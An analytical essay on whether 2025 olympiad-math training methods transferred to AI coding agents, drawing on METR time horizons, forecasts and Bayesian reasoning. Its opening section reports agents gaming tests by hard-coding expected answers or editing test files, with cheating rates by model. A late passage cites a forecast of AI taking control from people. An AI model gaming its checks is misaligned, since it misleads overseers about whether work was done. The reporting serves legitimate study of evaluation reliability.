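An agent that learns from automatic checks may learn to pass them without doing the work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied this with short programming problems in an environment where an agent could easily cheat, for instance by writing the expected test answers into its program or editing the test file. A language model asked to look for cheating was highly effective at recognising the clear cases, while additional hidden tests helped only a little. A model that reads the code can therefore be a useful grader even where tests already exist.

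By mid-2026, cheating was common enough to prevent METR from reliably measuring a leading model's time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. According to R&D World, the estimated 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

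The same model had received full marks on the 2026 Olympiad problems in both unofficial tests. A proof offers fewer such shortcuts, because graders read the argument itself and there is no test file to edit. A model that reasons well may use that ability either to do the task or to get around it.

Cheating rates vary greatly between models, which suggests that training can reduce them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a comparison that the safety company Gray Swan published in early December 2026. In its 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. The rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

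Cheating rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, the most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next best cheated 39% of the time, and Grok 78%. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's developers, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. If an agent stops cheating when told to, it was already able to avoid cheating, so part of the problem is what the agent aims for rather than what it can do.

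As agents improve, cheating makes verification harder for developers who rely on tests. A test that was adequate for a weak agent may be useless against one that can find the expected answers. Being able to run tests therefore doesn't guarantee that software will stay easy to verify.

### Proofs that a program is correct

Formal verification is an unusually direct route from mathematics to software. An engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do, and then proves that the code satisfies it. The proof can be written in Lean, the language AlphaProof used for Olympiad problems. A model that is good at formal mathematics should therefore have much of the skill needed.

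A proof can rule out faults that tests miss, such as the one in the calendar repair that passed every test but was wrong for 1900. A specification could state that the program accepts 29 February in exactly those years that are divisible by 4, except years divisible by 100 but not by 400. The faulty repair cannot be proved to meet this specification, because it fails for 1900. A repair that is proved to meet it is right for every year, including untested ones.

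Agents have become good at both mathematical and software proofs. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced in May that its agent Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of Putnam contest problems stated in formal language. Aleph also scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs about real software, compared with 69% for Harmonic's agent Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 100% on Verina, a test of verified programming. These figures come from a press release, which doesn't explain how the company trained or built the agent. They show that one system can do well on both kinds of proof, but not that practice on mathematical proofs made it better at software proofs.

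A proof of correctness covers only what the specification's author wrote down. If the author forgets the exception for years like 1900, a computer will accept a proof that the faulty repair is correct. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The author must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even a complete specification of behaviour usually omits running time, and it does not cover readability. A programmer could copy the leap-year rule into six places and prove every copy correct, but the proofs would not make the code any easier to maintain.

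Formal proof therefore makes it much easier to verify that code meets an exact specification, but leaves people the harder task of deciding what the specification should contain. Given such a specification, an agent can check and repair its work in the loop Greenblatt described, with a stronger check than tests provide. Deciding what to specify requires understanding what users want, and on FrontierCode, agents still have more trouble with missing instructions than with stated ones.

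### Which side of the 2025 dispute the evidence favours

METR's maintainer study makes it possible to estimate how many failures tests catch, the main remaining disagreement between Greenblatt and his critic. The five models made 475 attempts at the sample's 95 tasks and failed the automatic tests in 210 of them (44%). In about 35% of all attempts, the code passed the tests but would have failed the maintainers' review, and in the remaining 21% it would have passed both. Some of the rejections reflect strict reviewers, since the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human changes. Failed tests were therefore the larger problem for models of 2024 and 2025, as Greenblatt had thought.

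The balance was already changing within that period. The oldest of the five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed the tests on 68% of the tasks, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed them on 34%. Claude Opus 5 fails 4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers rejected a tenth of its passing changes for good reasons, there would be more than twice as many of those rejections as tasks it failed. But the human changes in METR's sample averaged only 17 lines. On larger tasks, such as those in DeepSWE, agents still fail many tests, often by narrow margins.

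Greenblatt was right that agentic coding could go very far on easily verified tasks alone, and his critic was right about what would limit agents after that. Greenblatt's correction from a factor of 4 to a factor of 20 supports this, because it means he had underestimated how much agents depend on good feedback. By late 2026, the best agents were limited less by their ability to write working code than by their ability to know, without being told, whether the work was complete and good.

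That barrier is not permanent. Mazeika told IT Brew that a year earlier the best agent could complete 2.5% of a set of freelance jobs, and the leading models now produce passable work on about a fifth of them. Many of those jobs have no obvious automatic check.

Whether OpenAI's 2025 methods would remove the limit depends on whether the model can use what it learns while doing a job. A better grader that only supplies rewards during training helps with the smaller of the two performance drops Greenblatt described. A model that also learns to judge its own unfinished work, as DeepSeek's prover did for proofs, could repair many more of its mistakes during a long job. For code, it would have to recognise a forgotten requirement or a poor design as reliably as a trained prover recognises a gap in an argument. Kimi K3's results suggest that skill with proofs does not automatically bring this ability,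 but the Surge experiment shows that direct practice on software can develop part of it.

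## What happened after the gold medals, and how forecasters used them

Greenblatt had predicted that nobody would notice a jump in coding ability when OpenAI's IMO methods reached its products. Coding agents improved faster than he forecast, but some models that surprised him came from Anthropic, which was then behind OpenAI in advanced mathematics. The evidence since July 2025 therefore gives some support to more than one interpretation.

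### Which products contained the new methods

OpenAI never gave a firm release date. Altman said the wait would be "many months" and that future models would use the new research techniques, according to the statement on Redwood Research's blog. Wei's thread, which Willison reproduced, gave the wait as "several months". Neither named the first product that would use the techniques, so outsiders don't know which release to examine. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is ruled out, but GPT-5.2 in December and every OpenAI model of 2026 are candidates. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring full marks on that year's Olympiad problems in unofficial tests, so the ability had reached the public by then, whether or not it came from those techniques.

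In August 2025, Google gave subscribers a faster version of Deep Think, which it described as a variation of its gold-medal model. In Google's own tests, this version performed at bronze level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. But Deep Think is a mode for answering hard questions, not a coding agent, so its release did not test whether the methods behind the gold medal help with work in a code repository.

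GPT-5 is still a useful baseline because it shows how fast coding was improving without OpenAI's new methods. Shortly before its release, one forecaster predicted that it would have a time horizon of 2.75 hours on METR's tasks, slightly below the recent trend. METR first estimated 2.3 hours and later revised that to 3.6, so the forecast was about right.

### Coding horizons after August 2025

In August 2025 Greenblatt calculated in a Redwood Research post that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. He thought a single jump with OpenAI's o3 in April might explain the faster rate, and expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

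The table shows how the horizon grew. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). All others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised earlier estimates using a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | First estimate (hours) | Revised estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
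| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

At Greenblatt's forecast rate of one doubling every 170 days, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 3.6 hours to about 7.5 hours by the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6, six months later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 104 days. That is close to the 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons* gives for models released in 2024 and 2025, or tenfold growth in a year. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too slow, but these measurements don't prove that, because 7.5 hours is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

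Some of the apparent acceleration came from METR's change of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones, even though the models tested were mostly the same. METR doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had an experience similar to Greenblatt's. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. She didn't take that figure literally, because the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR can't put an upper limit on a model's ability without enough tasks that the model fails, so nobody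 could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anyone looking for an effect of OpenAI's methods on coding in the summer of 2026 therefore had no precise measure.

Burnham thought the medal-winning models had mainly become more reliable. If that kind of reliability had spread to coding, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time (the 80% horizon) should have risen sharply. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. This is evidence against an early spread of reliability across the industry, but not against OpenAI's claim, since Opus 4.5 was not an OpenAI model.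 METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends over longer periods.

### Coding gains at a company that trailed in mathematics

In the April 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, the coding version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, were both well above his expectations. Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again, and Codex 5.3 and 5.4 probably did too.

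OpenAI's models fit the general-advance reading. Codex 5.2 appeared five or six months after the medals, roughly when Wei's "several months" would have ended, and GPT-5.2 was also very strong in mathematics. Anthropic's models are harder to explain that way, because the company evidently didn't need to lead in advanced mathematics to lead in coding. When Opus 4.5 took the lead on METR's coding tasks, it was far behind GPT-5.2 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and Opus 4.6 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro on them.

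Two companies with such different strengths made unexpectedly large gains in coding within weeks of each other. The simplest explanation is something both were doing, such as more RL on coding tasks. Anthropic may also have independently developed its own way to train on hard-to-verify work. If so, its progress would support OpenAI's view of what such methods can do.

By September 2026 the best models from the two companies were hard to separate in either subject.

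### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

By late 2026, AI had moved far beyond Olympiad mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The first Lean version of the proof had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

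Anthropic also credits Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, with solving two open problems in theoretical physics. One concerns the conditions under which hot radiation turns into a black hole in a simplified model of the universe. Mowshowitz quotes the announcement in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as a general model and sells it for many kinds of difficult work, including cybersecurity engineering. It also claims transfer directly, saying the model became substantially better at controlling robots, including on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots. This is good evidence that training now produces some skills that developers did not target, but Anthropic does not attribute the robot skills to mathematics in its announcement.

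The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of progress on hard-to-verify tasks than its fame suggests, because a computer can check every line of a Lean proof. In that respect it is more like AlphaProof's silver medal than the essay-style proofs of 2025. It does show that mathematics and coding can now overlap closely. Lean is a programming language, and shortening a proof of 17.4 million lines without breaking it is much like reorganising an enormous program that has a perfect set of tests. Greenblatt had found that agents do best on this kind of work.

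In the same issue that reported the proof, Mowshowitz called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one reader's opinion, but no program can check whether prose is good, and AI writing showed no sign of progress comparable to that in mathematics.

### METR's November 2026 reports

METR replaced its nearly exhausted task set on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on the skills that AI research requires. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at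 tasks that require judgement than at coding.

Two of the new tasks are directly relevant to OpenAI's 2025 claim. In one, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed, and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By then, sixteen months after the medals, models could judge proofs well enough to train on the results. Scoring an argument is similar to grading a proof, so a general ability to judge reasoning should have helped. The comparison is not exact, because philosophers agree less than mathematicians about what makes an argument good, and a model can lose marks for having different standards.

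Two weeks earlier, METR had published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic, based on 11 weeks its researchers spent there studying internal data and interviewing staff. Mowshowitz quotes their conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

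METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. METR's estimate of that share was about 80%, though uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and was not yet doing research alone. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

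The words "well-specified" limit what this finding can show. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

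Evidence from other companies suggests that the caution about easy tasks is justified. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times too long for real work at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google.

### Why the release record can't isolate transfer

Even if OpenAI had announced the exact day its IMO methods entered a product, it would still be unclear from the record what they did for coding, because the companies changed so much else at the same time. Greenblatt's explanations for the surprises of 2025 and 2026 include more RL, better scaffolding (the software that organises an agent's work), and a large increase in training compute that he expected to go mostly to pre-training. Any of these could improve a coding agent without any transfer from mathematics.

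Mathematics and coding can improve together because of a shared cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's coding horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Both sped up when reasoning models arrived, and those models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A shared cause like this makes it hard to tell whether skill in one subject transfers to the other, as it does with correlations between benchmarks.

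METR's findings at Anthropic complicate the question of transfer, because better coding agents help researchers build better models of every kind, including ones better at mathematics. Claude's mathematics improved very quickly in the first half of 2026, soon after its coding did. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's researchers were working faster with Claude's help. If so, progress in coding caused progress in mathematics through the company's staff and computers, not through anything the model learned from code.

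The effect is also likely to be small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Greenblatt's upper limit, a quarter of a year's progress, would multiply horizons by 1.45 if they double every 170 days and by 1.8 if they double every 3.5 months. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all the models attempt the same tasks, but even a 1.8-fold increase would be very hard to detect.

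A large effect is easier to rule out from the record than a small one. If the methods had doubled or tripled OpenAI's rate of progress in coding, and its competitors had nothing similar, OpenAI should have pulled clearly ahead at some point in 2026, but it did not. In April, for example, GPT-5.5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in mathematics but about level with it on the software benchmark APEX-SWE. Greenblatt's prediction that nobody would notice a jump has held up in this sense, although overall coding progress was faster than he expected.

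### Bets and markets on an AI gold medal

Forecasters had treated an IMO gold medal as a milestone for years before 2025. The best-known bet was between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano, who expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps more likely. In 2021 and 2022, Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They bet their reputations rather than money, and Yudkowsky won when AI reached gold in July 2025, the last year the bet covered.

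Christiano started at 4% and raised his forecast after reviewing ten past papers. He could imagine a very good theorem-proving system winning gold on two of them, thought four more were tough but possible, and considered the other four unlikely. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. He also said that an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and in 2025 the models missed one. Burnham later argued, in line with Christiano's review, that the result depended partly on which problems came up.

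The bettors also disagreed about what a gold medal would mean. Discussing a similar bet, Christiano described IMO problems as much easier than scientific research but not very far from it. He thought 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, could take AI from a gold medal to transforming research, provided developers also made a comparable effort to collect data and feedback for each kind of research. He therefore saw the medal as a sign of how much developers could achieve in other fields if they worked on them, and did not expect mathematical skill to transfer by itself.

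Another participant instead expected a specialised system to win, and thought it could learn mathematics by practising against a proof assistant such as Lean, which can check a machine's proofs, yet remain incompetent at most real-world tasks, much as AlphaGo was. AlphaProof's silver medal in 2024 fitted that prediction quite well. The 2025 gold medals did not, because general language models won them by writing proofs in ordinary language. How the models won gold is more informative about transfer than their score.

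The gold medals also surprised traders on prediction markets, who had put the chance of one at under 20%. Some commenters thought the traders had been careless, since Google had already reported that Deep Think scored 49% on the USAMO. But one of them calculated that this score implied only about 37% to 45% of the marks at the IMO, where gold required 83%.

### Did coding horizons predict the medals?

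After the announcement, one commenter argued that METR's coding data had made the medals predictable. The commenter started with o3, which could complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier, and the commenter allowed six more months for the usual delay between finishing a model and releasing it. If the length of the math tasks that models can complete doubles every three months, nine months of progress gives three doublings, from 20 minutes to 160. Contestants had an average of 90 minutes per problem and needed 83% of the marks for gold, so a model that completes 160-minute tasks 80% of the time should be about good enough.

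The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table repeats the calculation with different doubling times, and with and without the six-month delay.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 3 months | Horizon after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 minutes | 160 minutes |
| 4 months | 34 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 7 months, METR's original estimate | 27 minutes | 49 minutes |

Only two of the six results exceed 90 minutes. Another participant started from Deep Think and reached the opposite conclusion. Deep Think had scored about 50% on the USAMO in May, and the tasks models complete 50% of the time are typically four times as long as those they complete 80% of the time. Reaching 80% would therefore take two doublings of task length, or six months, and only two months had passed. The same participant objected that a coding horizon can't simply be applied to proofs. The commenter replied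 that the forecast had preceded the result, but the published calculation had not.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a rougher trend from Wei, in which AI progressed from school math problems that take top humans about 0.1 minutes, to harder benchmarks that take 1 and then 10 minutes, to IMO problems that take about 100 minutes. Because all these problems are mathematical, the trend doesn't require extrapolating from coding to proofs, but it has only four points and no dates.

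If coding horizons did predict the medals, the medals should hardly have changed anyone's forecast for coding, because forecasters who followed the trend would have learned only that it was continuing. The claim therefore supports the view that the medals were little news, even though the commenter used the same method to argue that AI would match the researchers at leading companies by early 2027.

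### How Greenblatt changed his timeline

The Olympiad had little effect on Greenblatt's forecasts for the full automation of AI research. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that this would happen by the start of 2029. In August, after the release of GPT-5, he lowered that estimate to about 15%.

He had thought that greatly increased RL might produce an eight-hour horizon by mid-2025, but GPT-5's was between two and four hours. He also worked backwards from 2029. AI would probably first need to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which would require the horizon to double every 96 days. He gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he expected automating research engineering to take more than another year, and automating the rest, including choosing what to investigate, to take perhaps 3 to 18 months more.

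By April 2026 his estimate was just under 30%, but he had begun to use a weaker milestone, at which a company would be better off dismissing all its researchers than returning to the AI of 2020. He gave that milestone 30%. He gave full automation, in which dismissing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%, a 26% chance, almost the same as at the start of 2025.

He raised the estimate mainly because of the new models, the very large software tasks that agents had completed, and the accelerating progress he saw on such tasks. He also expected more pre-training and better scaffolding to bring further gains in 2026. He did not cite the Olympiad as a reason when he lowered the estimate or when he raised it.

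The trend in horizons alone would have justified a smaller change in Greenblatt's forecast. A reader commenting on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pointed out that 80% horizons were doubling every 125 days. At that rate AI would reach month-long tasks in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt's August post implied, yet he had moved his central estimate for full automation by two years. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress. Much of the revision therefore rested on his own judgement and trials rather than on a published measurement.

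Even the higher estimate may have been too cautious about the pace of research. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. After METR's report, several forecasters shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that they included the AI Futures Project and Christiano, and that Christiano now thought AI might be on course to take control from people within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. These forecasters were responding to evidence of how fast AI companies were working, which bears on automation far more directly than a contest score does.

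### How much a gold medal should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much the medals themselves should count. Call the advance "general" if it also improves coding agents and other hard-to-verify work, and "narrow" if it helps only with proofs. Let *p* be the probability that the advance is general before the result is known, *g* the chance of a gold medal if it is general, and *n* the chance if it is narrow. After a gold medal, the probability that the advance is general is

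*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*n*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.5, *g* is 0.6 and *n* is 0.4. A narrow method clearly had a reasonable chance of success, since AlphaProof had come within a point of gold the year before. These values give 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. A forecaster who began undecided should therefore still be close to undecided, and one who began at 20% should move only to 27%.

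Odds are often easier to work with. An undecided forecaster starts at 1 to 1, and the medal multiplies those odds by *g*/*n*, which is 1.5. The update depends on this ratio, not on how surprising the medal was. If *g* and *n* had been 6% and 4%, the medal would have been a shock, but the forecaster would still have ended at 60%. The markets' surprise is therefore a poor guide to whether the methods transfer.

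Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Multiplying by 1.5 again for Google's medal would raise the probability to 69%, but that medal adds little once a forecaster knows about OpenAI's. Both companies' models faced the same unusually easy exam, and Epoch AI points out that earlier systems had already been close to this level.

Other observations could change the forecast more. Each row of the table starts from 60% and uses further illustrative probabilities. The last two rows describe an experiment in which a developer further trains one of two copies of a coding agent on graded proofs, then has maintainers review the repository work of both.

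| Observation | Chance if general | Chance if narrow | Ratio | New probability that the advance is general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding improves faster than forecast | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 65% |
| A company behind in mathematics takes the lead in coding | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 53% |
| Proof training improves the agent's repository work | 0.7 | 0.07 | 10 | 94% |
| Proof training makes no difference | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 33% |

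The first two rows describe events from late 2025 and early 2026. Both have ratios near 1 because RL on code, pre-training and scaffolding could have produced these events whether the advance was general or narrow. The two ratios nearly cancel out, leaving the forecaster at 58%.

The experiment would be much more informative because the two copies would differ only in the proof training. A positive result would be hard to explain if the advance were narrow. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since the training might have been too short or the agent might already have had most of the skills that proofs teach. OpenAI has the model, the grader and the coding agents to run it. Outsiders could try a smaller version using methods published by DeepSeek or NVIDIA, though results from a weaker agent might not hold for the best ones.
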